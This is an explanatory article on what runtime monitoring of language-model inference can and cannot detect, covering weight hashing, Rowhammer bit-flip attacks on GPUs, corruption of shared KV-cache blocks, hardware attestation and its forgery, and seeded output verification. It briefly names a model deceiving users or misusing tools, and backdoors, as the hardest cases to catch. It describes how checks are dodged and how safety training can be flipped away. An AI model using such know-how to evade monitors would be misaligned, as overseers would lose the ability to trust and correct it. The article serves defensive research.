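# What runtime monitoring of language model inference can detect and what it cannot

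## How a language model produces text and where a monitor can look

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its developers train it on a large amount of writing, and the training sets billions of numbers, called weights, that determine what the model computes from then on. Inference is running the trained model to produce text. Runtime monitoring means observing the model during inference, while it serves real requests. A monitor can look at the weights in memory, the intermediate numbers the model computes, the probabilities it gives to possible next words, and the text and actions it produces.

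People monitor inference for different reasons. A company that pays for one model may want to check that it isn't getting answers from a cheaper one. The operator of the service may worry about a memory fault, about users who get the model to break its safety rules, or about what the model does once it can reach a company's files. All these checks happen at some point in the same short pipeline, and a monitor's position there largely determines what it can detect.

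### From weights to text

Software first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer combines the numbers it receives with its own weights and passes the results, called activations, to the next layer. The weights stay the same across requests, but the activations depend on the input and are discarded almost immediately unless the system is set up to record them.

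Within each layer a mechanism called attention lets the current token draw on earlier ones. For that it needs two sets of numbers per earlier token, the keys and the values. They don't change once computed, so serving software keeps them in memory, in the KV cache. Li, Wang and Chen (2026), in *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy*, a survey of how serving systems manage this memory, describe two phases of work. In prefill, the model processes the prompt, and each attention layer writes keys and values for every prompt token into the cache. In decode, the model produces one token per step; each step reads the whole cache so far and appends one new entry per layer. The cache for one request takes up

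2 × L × H × D × S × b bytes,

where L is the number of layers, H the number of key-value heads (parallel units of the attention mechanism), D the count of numbers per head, S the number of tokens and b the bytes per number. The 2 stands for keys and values. For a model built like Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, with L = 80, H = 8, D = 128 and b = 2, that makes 320 KiB per token and about 40 GiB for a prompt of 128,000 tokens or so.

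The cache matters to a monitor because it persists after the step that wrote it. If an entry later changes in memory, the changed value feeds into every later token of that request. Serving systems also let requests that begin with the same text share cache blocks, so a damaged block can affect several customers. Damage to the weights spreads further because every customer's request uses the same weights. Each decode step reads them along with the cached state, as *A Controlled Experimental Evaluation of Configuration and Cache Architecture in LLM Serving* (2026) explains.

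At the top of the stack the model computes a raw score for each token in its vocabulary. These scores are the logits. The softmax formula turns them into probabilities:

P(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, a setting of the service. Software called the sampler then draws one token at random according to these probabilities. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the top token, and a high one spreads it out. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, define a log probability as the logarithm of P(i) at T = 1, so it reflects the model's logits and does not depend on the temperature the sampler uses.

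The sampler has other settings besides temperature. The reference page for OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the interface programs use to send requests to the company's models, also lists top-p and logit bias. Top-p restricts the draw to the most likely tokens that together hold a given share of the probability. Logit bias is a number between −100 and 100 that the customer can add to a token's logit before sampling.

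The chosen token is added to the output and becomes the input to the next step. A model with tools can also output tool calls, which are structured text that names a function and gives its inputs. The model only produces the text, and a surrounding program reads it and runs the function, which might delete a file, for example. A monitor can therefore stop the action after the model writes the call but before the program runs the function.

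### What the sampler throws away

A model with a vocabulary of three tokens, A, B and C, might assign them logits of 2, 1 and 0. An alteration to the model could then raise B's logit to 1.8.

| Logits | Temperature | P(A) | P(B) | P(C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 0) | 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| (2, 1.8, 0), altered | 1 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.07 |
| (2, 1, 0) | 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

An observer who can read the logits sees the change immediately. A single output is most likely to be A both before and after the change, so it doesn't reveal the difference. If the service always picks the top token, repeating this prompt won't help. At temperature 1, repetition does help, because B's share of draws has risen from 24% to 42%. An observer who knows the old rate needs about sixty draws to detect the change 90% of the time with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

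In the bottom row, the model is unchanged and only the temperature has doubled, yet A's share has fallen to the same 0.51. Someone who counts only the A's therefore can't tell a changed sampler from a changed model. A customer can also legitimately request a logit bias of +0.8 on B, which produces exactly the probabilities of the altered model. So even a monitor with access to all the probabilities used for sampling needs a record of the settings the customer requested.

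Experiments on real models show that log probabilities hold far more information about a model than its text does. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to tell the text of four models from the text of their quantised copies, which store the weights in fewer bits to save memory and money. With 10,000 training samples from each version, the classifiers' accuracy stayed between 48.7% and 51.7%, about the same as guessing. In earlier work, the same kind of classifier had told quite different models apart with about 98% accuracy. Chauvin and colleagues sent a one-letter prompt, asked for one token back, and used that token's log probabilities to detect changes as small as a single step of fine-tuning (further training on new examples). They tested open models of at most 8 billion parameters, so their results don't establish how sensitive the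 method is on the largest models.

Logits also vary when nothing is wrong. A server processes requests in batches, the other requests in a batch slightly affect the arithmetic, and successive requests may run on different processors. When Chauvin and colleagues sent the letter "x" to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 over two weeks, the log probability of a given token fluctuated around its average. *IMMACULATE* (2026) points out that such fluctuations can change which token is chosen when two are nearly tied, and because each token affects the ones after it, the rest of the text can then differ too. Two different answers to the same prompt are therefore weak evidence of tampering, even with random sampling switched off.

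### Four questions

It helps to keep apart four things that people want a monitor to tell them.

- Is this the intended model? The concern is identity: whether the weights in use are the ones the provider advertised or the developer approved.
- Was the computation done correctly? The right weights can still give wrong results through a hardware fault, a software bug or interference with the cache.
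- Is the input an attack? A user, or a document that the model reads, may contain text written to make the model break its rules.
- Is the model's conduct acceptable? The model may deceive its users or misuse a tool without any attacker being involved.

A reassuring answer to one of these questions is little evidence about the others. A prompt can defeat the model's safety training even when the weights are genuine and every multiplication is correct, and a cheaper substitute model may behave impeccably. Some real cases don't fit neatly under any one question. Chauvin and colleagues describe three incidents in 2025 in which users of the platform X got a version of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, with a modified system prompt, the standing instructions that a provider places before every conversation. The company blamed two of the incidents on rogue employees and one on a bad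 update. Comparing the weights alone would not have caught these changes, so an operator's definition of the "intended model" should cover the whole configuration, including the system prompt.

An alarm also does not identify its cause. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes a check meant to catch someone smuggling a model's weights out through its answers. The check detects departures from expected inference, so it also flags ordinary bugs. The paper counts this as a benefit, and it is one for the people who maintain the servers, but an investigator still has to find out whether a bug or smuggling caused the alarm.

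The table lists the main things that can go wrong and the earliest point at which evidence of each could appear, though there may be no reliable way to read that evidence.

| What goes wrong | Question it belongs to | Where it could first show | What still looks normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered weights | Intended model, or correct computation if a fault did it | The weights in memory, against a trusted copy | The prompt, the sampler's settings, often the text |
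| Altered cache | Correct computation | The stored keys and values, before the next step reads them | The weights |
| Changed sampler | Correct computation | The sampler's settings and its choice of token | Weights, and the logits for a given input |
| Substituted model | Intended model | The weights loaded on the server; from outside, log probabilities or many samples of text | The model's name in the response |
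| Manipulative prompt | Attack in the input | The input text, then the activations during prefill | Weights, cache, sampler |
| Planted behaviour (a backdoor, which appears only when a secret trigger is present) | Acceptable conduct | Possibly the weights; otherwise the activations or output once the trigger appears | Weights that match the developer's release exactly |
| The model's own misconduct | Acceptable conduct | Possibly the activations; otherwise the written reasoning, the answer or the tool call | Weights, cache, sampler, prompt |

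The cases in the last two rows are harder to detect than the rest. When weights have been altered, there is in principle a good copy to compare them against. If someone planted a behaviour during training, the official copy contains it too, and a model that misbehaves without anyone having planted the behaviour may never have had a clean version.

### Who can see what

The operator, meaning whoever runs the servers, can arrange to see every stage: weights, activations, cache, logits, sampler, text and tool calls. Operators cannot record everything, because the cached state takes up 320 KiB per token, so they have to choose in advance what to check.

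A customer sees the text and sometimes a few log probabilities. Cai and colleagues checked eleven providers in March 2025 and found that seven returned log probabilities in some form, two of them for only a single token. Chauvin and colleagues later found that 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to hundreds of models, returned between 5 and 20 log probabilities. (An endpoint is one model as served by one provider.) OpenAI documents up to 20 per position, but support depends on the model. In the thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* on the company's forum, users report an error message that log probabilities aren't supported for reasoning models, which work through a task in text before they answer. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* describes a layer that lets programs written for OpenAI's interface use Anthropic's Claude models. The layer ignores requests for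 log probabilities and leaves that field empty. It also withholds the model's reasoning text, though Anthropic's own interface can return a summary of it.

The numbers that would let a customer check the model also reveal something about how it is built, so providers have a reason to limit access to them. Cai and colleagues report that several major providers removed or restricted the logit-bias setting after researchers showed that they could use it to reconstruct full logits.

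An outside auditor can examine only what the operator gives access to. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish four kinds of access: black-box (sending inputs and reading outputs), grey-box (some internal information, such as activations or sampling probabilities), white-box (full access to the system, including the weights and the ability to fine-tune) and outside-the-box (documentation, training data and deployment details). They argue that black-box audits miss rare failures and backdoors because auditors can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the necessary minimum because its results are guaranteed to reflect how the system behaves in practice.

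That guarantee seems too strong, because Cai and colleagues describe a provider that recognises likely audit questions and sends only those to the genuine model. But the defence is right that an auditor can study a copy of the weights as deeply as he likes and still not know what the servers are running today, which matters particularly for runtime monitoring.

Outside evaluators have gained more access in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic gave six researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, nearly the same access to internal systems as its employees have, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on November 16, and one of them, the interpretability company Goodfire, will analyse model internals. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*,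 welcomes the choice of assessors but judges that the terms fall short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had pledged. The companies still decide much of what outsiders see, as Tom's Guide stresses in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. They are cautious partly for security reasons. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists model theft and stolen credentials among the risks of letting evaluators in.

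### How to score a monitor, and against what

Most monitors give each case a score and flag those above a threshold that the operator picks. The detection rate is the share of bad cases flagged, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases flagged. Suppose three attacks score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four harmless requests score 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. A threshold of 0.5 flags two of the three attacks and one of the four harmless requests. Lowering it to 0.35 flags all three attacks and still only one harmless request, while raising it to 0.65 flags no harmless requests but still misses one attack.

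Because both rates depend on the threshold, researchers often report a number that doesn't. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random bad case scores above a random harmless one. In the example, the attack scores higher in eleven of the twelve such pairs, so the AUROC is 0.92. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Chauvin and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.915 for their log-probability test on 290 altered copies of five models, and 0.670 for a rival test that compares sampled text.

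A high AUROC can be misleading because it averages over all thresholds, including those with false-positive rates too high for any service to tolerate. A 5% false-positive rate is respectable in a journal, but a test with that rate, run every hour against an honest provider, raises more than one false alarm a day on average. Where real attacks are rare, most alarms can be false even at a much lower rate.

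Many monitors score how unusual a case is, so their scores depend on what counts as usual. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier monitors and finds that one needs labelled examples of each attack, another needs a trusted clean model running alongside, and another needs statistics on how individual neurons behave. The paper's own method needs neither labelled attacks nor a second model. It measures how smoothly the activations change from layer to layer, which still requires knowing how smooth a clean run is.

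Checks on the computation can't simply compare a run with a correct one, because honest runs differ from one another. *IMMACULATE* instead defines an ideal run at full numerical precision and measures how far real runs deviate from it. Rounding errors are expected to cause small, predictable deviations, and a substituted model larger ones. In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) observe that honest providers serve the same model in many legitimate ways, so a fair test should flag only behavior outside that whole range. Their test stayed within its false-alarm limit on all 26 plainly honest endpoints they tried.

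The reference must also be trustworthy, because a better score can't correct for a bad reference. If a customer starts recording log probabilities after the provider has already swapped the model, the baseline will be steady but will describe the wrong model. The monitor will then raise an alarm when the provider restores the right one.

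## Checking that the weights and cached data have not been altered

For the weights, the trusted reference is the copy that the developer approved. Checking a busy server takes five steps.

1. The developer signs the model file after approving it.
2. Each server verifies the signature before it loads the file.
3. The server re-checks the weights while they sit in memory.
4. It checks cached keys and values before reusing them.
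5. The hardware attests which software the server is running.

Memory needs its own checks because data loaded from an intact file can later be damaged. Attestation is also needed because an intruder who controls a server can make it report that every check passed.

### Signing the file and verifying it at loading

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called the hash. The same file always gives the same hash. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, splits the file into 512-bit blocks and mixes each block into a 256-bit running state in 64 rounds. The state after the last block is the hash. Any change to the file, even to a single bit, produces a very different hash. For example, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while the hash of "Hello", which differs by one bit in the usual text encoding, begins 185f8db3.

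If two files have the same SHA-256 hash, their bytes are, for practical purposes, identical. Nobody has published two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, and the chance that a damaged file keeps its old hash is about 1 in 2²⁵⁶.

An intruder could replace both the model file and the hash stored next to it, so the developer signs the hash with a private key kept off the serving machines. Anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature, but only the holder of the private key can make a new one. Before loading the model, the server hashes the file, compares the result with the signed hash, and does not start if they differ. One signed list can also hold the hashes of the system prompt and the default sampler settings, which would expose changes like those made to Grok.

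A hash check shows whether a file is identical to the signed one, but not how much it differs. A quantised copy stores each weight in fewer bits, so nearly every byte of its file differs from the original and the hashes don't match, even though the text the model generates may hardly change, as Cai and colleagues found. The mismatch is correct, since the file isn't the signed one, but the check can't distinguish quantisation from sabotage. An operator who quantises a model has to treat the result as a separate release and have it tested, hashed and signed again. Converting the file to another format also breaks the match, even when every weight keeps its value.

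### How bits change in memory

*LM-Fix* (Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) lists cosmic radiation and electromagnetic interference among the causes of accidental changes, and a larger model has more bits exposed to them. Attackers can also change bits deliberately, for example through Rowhammer, a weakness of memory chips that lets a program flip bits in rows of memory next to its own, including rows that belong to another user. Researchers have studied Rowhammer on ordinary processors since 2014. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) showed it for the first time on a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most language models.

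Lin and colleagues attacked an Nvidia RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 GB of GDDR6 memory. They produced eight single-bit flips across four memory banks. One flip was enough to push the accuracy of each of five image-recognition models below 1%. In one case accuracy fell from 80% to 0.1%.

A single bit can do this because of how computers store fractions. A 16-bit floating-point number has a sign, an exponent that sets its scale, and a fraction that sets its digits. If a weight is 0.5, flipping the lowest bit of the fraction changes it to about 0.5005, which hardly matters. Flipping the top bit of the exponent changes it to 32,768, and that one weight then dominates any sum it contributes to.

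A language model that has lost its safety training but still writes fluently is harder for an operator to spot than a classifier that gets almost everything wrong. Tahmasivand and colleagues cite attacks that removed safety training while leaving the model fluent by flipping between 5 and 25 bits. Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026) report in *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* that one of these attacks, PrisonBreak, used Rowhammer on a GPU, and that cards with GDDR memory commonly come with error correction switched off.

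Error-correcting memory (ECC) stores extra check bits beside each group of data bits. On every read, the hardware recomputes the check bits and uses the pattern of mismatches to correct one wrong bit or detect that two are wrong. Three wrong bits can produce the same pattern as a single error elsewhere, in which case the hardware changes a correct bit and returns the wrong value as if it were correct. All the GPUHammer flips were single, so ECC would have corrected them. On the A6000, ECC reduces speed by up to 10% and memory capacity by 6.25%. Lin and colleagues saw no flips on an A100, a data-centre card with a different memory type called HBM.

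Three more GPU attacks, GPUBreach, GDDRHammer and GeForge, became public in April 2026. The Hacker News reported that all three gave an ordinary user's program access to memory it had no right to, and that GPUBreach also took over the host computer. GPUBreach did so even when the IOMMU, a hardware unit that restricts which parts of main memory a card can reach, was switched on. University of Toronto Mississauga's *U of T researchers discover graphics card vulnerability* (2026) says the team had warned Nvidia, Google, Amazon Web Services and Microsoft in November 2025. Takeover of the host is worse for a monitor than a damaged weight because the intruder can also rewrite the checking program.

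ECC still stopped GPUBreach, but *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, August 2026) reports an attack that overcame ECC on four workstation cards and produced 500 to 23,500 times as many bit flips as earlier GPU attacks. *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that, with ECC on, the researchers recorded 387 double errors that the hardware detected but couldn't fix, and two triple errors that it silently turned into wrong values. On an A6000, the attack also forced a card reset every two hours.

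Judging by those counts, ECC cannot be relied on to correct the errors, but it can warn an operator about them. The hardware reported nearly two hundred uncorrectable errors for each silent one, so an operator who watched the error counts would have had plenty of warning. The researchers advise treating a sudden rise in corrected errors as an attack in progress. Nvidia's guidance, relayed by OSG (2026), which supports shared computing for research, also recommends watching for uncorrectable errors, unexpected resets and remapped memory rows. It warns against relying on ECC alone and recommends adding IOMMU isolation.

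It is uncertain how much of this applies to a large commercial model. The attacker needs to run a program on the same card, and The Next Web reports that the researchers found no flips on HBM, the memory in cards such as the A100. It also relays a report that the takeover could still work on the A100, but nobody seems to have demonstrated this. An operator who gives each customer a separate card, or who runs only the company's own code, has more reason to expect accidental faults than Rowhammer, though the memory checks are the same for both.

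### Re-checking the weights while the server runs

The simplest check is to hash the weights again in memory. Serving software often rearranges weights or splits them across several cards, so their hash in memory may not match the signed hash of the file. The server therefore needs a second reference hash, computed right after it loads a verified file.

Seventy billion weights of two bytes each occupy 140 GB. If one processor core hashes 2 GB a second, hashing all of them takes 70 seconds. Splitting the weights into chunks and hashing each one separately lets several cores share the work and shows which chunk has changed.

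If the server completes a check every ten minutes, a change made at a random moment goes unnoticed for five minutes on average and ten at worst. A server that produces 2,000 tokens a second emits 600,000 tokens in five minutes, and customers have already received them by the time the alarm goes off. The operator needs a log of every request since the last good check to find out who got the doubtful answers.

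Hash checks miss a change that someone reverses before the next check. If someone alters the weights for two minutes, starting at a random time, a check every ten minutes has a one-in-five chance of detecting the change. An intruder who knows the schedule can avoid the checks, so they should run at unpredictable times.

Tahmasivand and colleagues built LM-Fix to check much more often. Before deployment, the operator runs a fixed test prompt through the model and stores the last layer's output before sampling. The server later reruns the prompt and compares the new output with the stored one. A changed weight in an early layer alters what the later layers receive, so the difference usually reaches the last layer's output. The stored reference takes up less than a kilobyte.

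The researchers injected 500,000 random single-bit flips into each of ten models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. They measured the slowdown from running a check after every user prompt. The ranges below run from the worst model to the best.

| Length of test prompt | Single flips detected | Added running time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 8–48% | 0.3–0.7% |
| 10 tokens | 66–97% | 0.5–0.9% |
| 200 tokens | 91.1–99.8% | 1.0–7.7% |
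| 1,000 tokens | 96.8–99.9% | 3.5–28.9% |

*LM-Fix* claims in its abstract to detect more than 94% of single bit flips at low overhead. With a 200-token prompt, the length it recommends, the detection rate is slightly below that for five of the ten models. Longer prompts improve detection because each extra token puts different numbers through the same weights, so a tiny change that rounding hides for one token may show for another.

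The bit flips that LM-Fix missed were mostly in the lowest bits of a weight, and they barely changed the models' perplexity on ordinary text. The researchers call these flips safe, which is reasonable for random faults. Their test of two published attacks that disable safety training is better evidence for deliberate faults. LM-Fix caught every variant, from 5 flips to 25, but the researchers ran this test on only one model, which had 3 billion parameters.

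The comparison requires exact equality, which could cause false alarms in service because logits vary slightly even on a server that is working correctly. An operator would probably have to run the test prompt in a fixed arrangement on the same hardware to avoid them. The test also can't detect damage to weights it doesn't use. Some large models use only a fraction of their weights for each token, so a short test prompt could miss whole sections of such a model.

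LM-Fix can run its check after the model has written an answer but before the server sends it. The server then sends nothing from an altered model that fails the check, whereas the ten-minute hash would have let 600,000 tokens through. However, the server must hold back each answer until it is finished and checked, and many services send text as the model produces it. LM-Fix also allows checks every few minutes instead, but this again delays detection.

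When the test fails, LM-Fix clears the processor's cache and tries again, in case the fault was there. If the mismatch persists, it compares each layer's output with a stored reference to find the damaged layer, then narrows the search to rows and columns of that layer's weights. It calculates the correct values from weighted sums saved in advance. For example, three weights might be stored as the whole numbers 4, 7 and 1, with a saved sum of 2×4 + 3×7 + 5×1 = 34. If a flipped bit turns the 7 into 15, the sum becomes 58. Dividing the excess of 24 by the multiplier 3 gives 8, so the second weight is 8 too large and should be 7. One saved sum can restore one weight, and restoring more weights takes more sums. LM-Fix reads the weights' bits as whole numbers in these calculations to avoid rounding errors.

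The saved sums needed to restore up to 50 weights per layer take up 1.9% to 5% of the model's memory. Tahmasivand and colleagues report that recovery is more than 100 times faster than reloading the model. This speed matters most on small devices that would have to fetch the model over a poor connection. A data centre with spare servers can take the faulty one out of service and reload the model without hurrying, which also preserves the evidence.

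### Checking shared cache blocks

Neither a hash of the weights nor LM-Fix protects the KV cache. The test prompt in LM-Fix produces its own keys and values, so the test can pass even when a customer's cached data is wrong. Yamamoto and Matsuura studied this gap in vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models. vLLM stores the cache in blocks, typically of 16 tokens, and requests that begin with the same text share one copy of the blocks for that text.

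The researchers used software to flip one bit at a time in these shared blocks, 2,400 times, on a model with 8 billion parameters. With random sampling switched off, they compared the answers before and after each flip. Between 20% and 92% of the requests that shared the block got a different answer, depending on which of a number's 16 bits was flipped. The text collapsed into repetition or nonsense in only 176 trials, most of them from flips of the top exponent bit. For 13 of the 16 positions, the answers nearly always stayed fluent, and a filter that looks for garbled text would miss changes in fluent answers. In one example, the name of an element changed from helium to oxygen in a sentence that otherwise read the same.

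The damage also lasted. In a second experiment, the researchers sent 100 requests in a row through each damaged block, 24,000 in total across two models, and the share of altered answers didn't decline. A popular block can stay in the cache indefinitely, because each request that uses it marks it as recently used. Requests with a different opening were unaffected, which makes the fault harder to see in statistics for the whole service.

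Yamamoto and Matsuura's remedy takes about 100 lines of code. When vLLM completes a block, it computes and stores a SHA-256 hash of the block's contents across all layers. Before a new request reuses the block, vLLM hashes the contents again. If the hashes differ, it discards the block and recomputes the keys and values from the prompt. The check caught all 120 flips that the researchers injected and raised no false alarms in 3,000 requests without a fault. The server can require an exact match because it rehashes the stored bytes instead of repeating the computation that produced them.

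Nobody signed the cached data in advance, so a matching hash shows only that the block hasn't changed since the server hashed it. If the keys and values were already wrong, the hash will still match. A bit flip can also occur after the check but before the GPU reads the block, or after a block becomes available but before the server hashes it. The next check finds the flip, so the damage is limited to one batch of requests.

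The check's effect on speed is less settled than its detection rate. Yamamoto and Matsuura measured 13.80 tokens a second with the check and 13.69 without it, a difference they attributed to noise. But they sent one request at a time, on a machine whose processor and GPU share memory. Most servers have separate GPU memory, so each 2.25 MiB block of this model's cached data would have to be copied to the processor for hashing. A system prompt of 1,600 tokens fills 100 blocks, or 225 MiB. At 100 requests a second, the checks would move about 22 GiB every second. Hashing on the GPU would avoid the transfer, and the researchers suggest it could also narrow the timing gaps.

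The researchers disclosed the problem in April 2026, but vLLM's maintainers declined the patch because they found the attack implausible in current deployments. Their objection is reasonable, since nobody has shown that an attacker can flip bits in a chosen shared block in a real server's memory, and the experiments assumed that this was possible. Four months later, GPUThor made flips far easier to produce on some cards, but it didn't solve the problem of aiming them at a particular block. The check would be useful even without attackers, because an accidental flip in a popular block would corrupt answers in the same way.

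### Attesting the machine

All these checks are programs, so someone who takes over the server can replace them with programs that always report success. Attestation places part of the trust in the chip instead, using a trusted execution environment (TEE), a set of hardware protections that isolates software and its memory even from the machine's administrator. According to Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail*, Intel, AMD and Nvidia promise that such hardware will protect the integrity and secrecy of whole virtual machines or GPUs even when an attacker fully controls the system's software.

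When the protected software starts, the chip hashes the code it loads and stores the hashes, called measurements. To check what the server is running, a verifier sends it a fresh random number. The chip's attestation software returns a report containing the measurements and that number, signed with a key that the chip maker has certified. The random number prevents the server from replaying an old report. The verifier checks the signature, then compares the measurements with those of the approved software. If the approved software refuses to load weights without a valid signature, the report is also indirect evidence about the weights.

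The attestation report covers what the machine loaded. A bit that flips after loading doesn't change the measurements, so the server still has to check its memory.

The scheme is secure only if the signing key stays secret. In October 2025 researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published TEE.fail, an attack on the memory protection that the scheme relies on. According to Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), the researchers attached a device that reads encrypted data as it passes over the memory connection, and they could work out the contents of some of it. The attack extends earlier work on older machines to recent Intel server processors with DDR5 memory, including the Xeon 6.

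If the exposed data includes an attestation key, whoever recovers it can forge attestations. A forged report could list approved software for a machine that is running something else, and the verifier would accept it because the signature is valid.

Such an attacker needs physical access to the machine to fit the device. Intel says that physical attacks of this kind are outside the scope of its technology's protections, and that the new research doesn't change its position. This is tolerable for a company that rents a server and worries about hackers or other tenants, because the data centre keeps those people out of the building. The gap is much larger for a customer or regulator who wants proof of what the provider itself is running, because the provider owns the machines and can open them at any time. Anyone who suspects the provider might tamper with them needs evidence from outside the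 machine, for instance from a second machine that recomputes some of the outputs.

Even with a genuine attestation, a matching hash proves only that the model is the one the developer signed. It does not show that the model is safe, because a backdoor planted before signing would be part of the signed model.

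## Checking that the output came from the claimed model and settings

An auditor who distrusts a provider's machines can run a trusted copy of the model elsewhere and compare its answers with the provider's. Servers using the same weights and settings sometimes give different answers, so a difference alone doesn't prove a fault or a substitution. The auditor has to know how much disagreement is normal.

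### Why honest servers disagree

Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions affects the total. For example, bf16, a 16-bit number format common in language models, can represent 256 and 258 but not 257. Adding 1 to 256 therefore gives 256 after rounding, and adding another 1 gives 256 again. Adding the two 1s first gives 256 + 2 = 258. Servers usually keep running totals at higher precision, which makes the differences much smaller, but a model adds up billions of products for each token, so some differences remain.

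The order of the additions depends on the type of card, the software version, how many cards share the model, and how many other requests are in the batch. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few specialised parts of the network, add another source of variation. Each part has limited capacity, so a token's route can depend on other customers' tokens.

When two tokens are nearly tied, these differences can change the answer. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which Thinking Machines Lab sent the same prompt 1,000 times to a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters. The model produced 80 different answers, even though the sampler always took the top token. An auditor who required identical text would have repeatedly accused an honest server.

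The same lab wrote GPU routines whose results don't depend on the batch. If the provider and the auditor both use them, on the same type of card with the same software, the auditor can require an exact match. But large services mix cards and software, so most auditors will need a test that tolerates small differences.

### Recomputing the draw

Random sampling creates a bigger problem than rounding, because an honest provider may draw any of several tokens. Karvonen and colleagues' method, Token-DiFR (short for "divergence from reference"), removes most of that freedom by fixing the random numbers in advance.

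The check relies on a sampling method that many serving programs, including vLLM, use to draw tokens. The sampler adds a random number to each logit and picks the token with the highest total. The random numbers follow the Gumbel distribution, so each token is chosen with exactly its softmax probability. The software generates these numbers from a starting number called the seed, so anyone with the same seed and sampling code can reproduce them.

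1. The provider and the verifier agree on the model, the sampler's settings and the seed.
2. The provider generates an answer in the usual way.
3. The verifier runs the prompt and the finished answer through a trusted copy of the model, which gives the logits at every position.
4. The verifier regenerates the random numbers and works out which token it would have drawn at each position.
5. It scores each reported token by how far its total falls short of the highest total.
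6. It averages the scores over many tokens and compares the result with averages from honest servers.

In step 3 the verifier scores each token given the provider's preceding text, rather than writing its own answer, so one early difference doesn't invalidate the rest of the comparison. It can also process the whole answer at once, as in prefill, which typically gives three to five times the throughput of generating text.

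The score for one token is

δ = (ℓ[v] + T × g[v]) − (ℓ[r] + T × g[r]),

where r is the token the provider reported, v is the token the verifier would have drawn, ℓ stands for the verifier's logits, g for the shared random numbers and T for the temperature. With three tokens and a temperature of 1, the numbers might be these:

| Token | Verifier's logit | Shared noise | Total | Score if reported |
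|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2.04 | 0.30 | 2.34 | 0 |
| Second | 1.88 | 0.45 | 2.33 | 0.01 |
| Third | 0.50 | 1.20 | 1.70 | 0.64 |

The verifier would have drawn the first token. If the provider reports the second, it misses by 0.01, which a tiny rounding difference in the logits can explain. The third token misses by 0.64, which is suspicious if misses of that size recur. Without the seed, the verifier would have no reason to suspect the third token, because its ordinary probability here is about 10%.

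If top-p or a similar setting should have excluded the reported token, the formula gives an infinite score. The verifier therefore caps each score so that a few outliers don't dominate the average.

A miss of 0.64 is more suspicious for some models and hardware than for others. On honest servers running Llama 3.1 8B, only about one token in 1,000 missed by more than 0.15. But on one honest setup of a larger Qwen3 model, about one token in 100 missed by more than 0.6, so one such miss proves very little. The verifier has to collect scores from servers it trusts before it can set a threshold.

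### What the seeded check catches and misses

Karvonen and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, on answers to 2,000 prompts. They generated answers with the claimed settings on two types of GPU and in several software setups, then changed one setting at a time. The table gives the AUROC for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three to check.

| Tokens averaged | Wrong seed | Weights cut to 4 bits | KV cache cut to 8 bits | Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 |
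|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.53 |
| 300 | 1.00 | 0.999 | 0.92 | 0.56 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.77 |

The check needs this many tokens because even a wrong configuration usually produces the token the verifier expects. A 4-bit copy of this model matched the verifier's token 93% of the time. With the wrong seed, the tokens still matched 85% of the time, because at most positions one token is so likely that the random numbers rarely change which one is chosen.

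The paper's main result, an AUROC above 0.999 for detecting 4-bit weights within 300 tokens, averages over all thresholds. If the verifier may flag at most 1% of honest batches, the comparable figure is 0.977 at 300 tokens and 1.00 at 1,000 tokens. Under the same limit, the temperature check did no better than guessing, even at 10,000 tokens.

It missed the temperature change because the honest baseline mixed two types of GPU, the A100 and the H200, whose outputs differ more on this model than on the two smaller, 8-billion-parameter models. Mixing GPUs made almost no difference on those smaller models. When the verifier used the same GPU and software setup as the provider, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect the change.

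Cross-entropy, a simpler statistic, did catch the temperature change on mixed hardware. It is the average negative log probability that the verifier's model gives to the reported tokens, and it needs no seed. A higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more common, so the average rises. Detecting quantisation, however, takes roughly five to ten times as many tokens with cross-entropy as with the seeded check. A dishonest provider can also adjust the sampler so that a quantised model gives the expected average. When Karvonen and colleagues tried this, cross-entropy performed near chance, while the seeded check still worked. Both checks take little computation once the verifier has the logits, so a verifier can run both.

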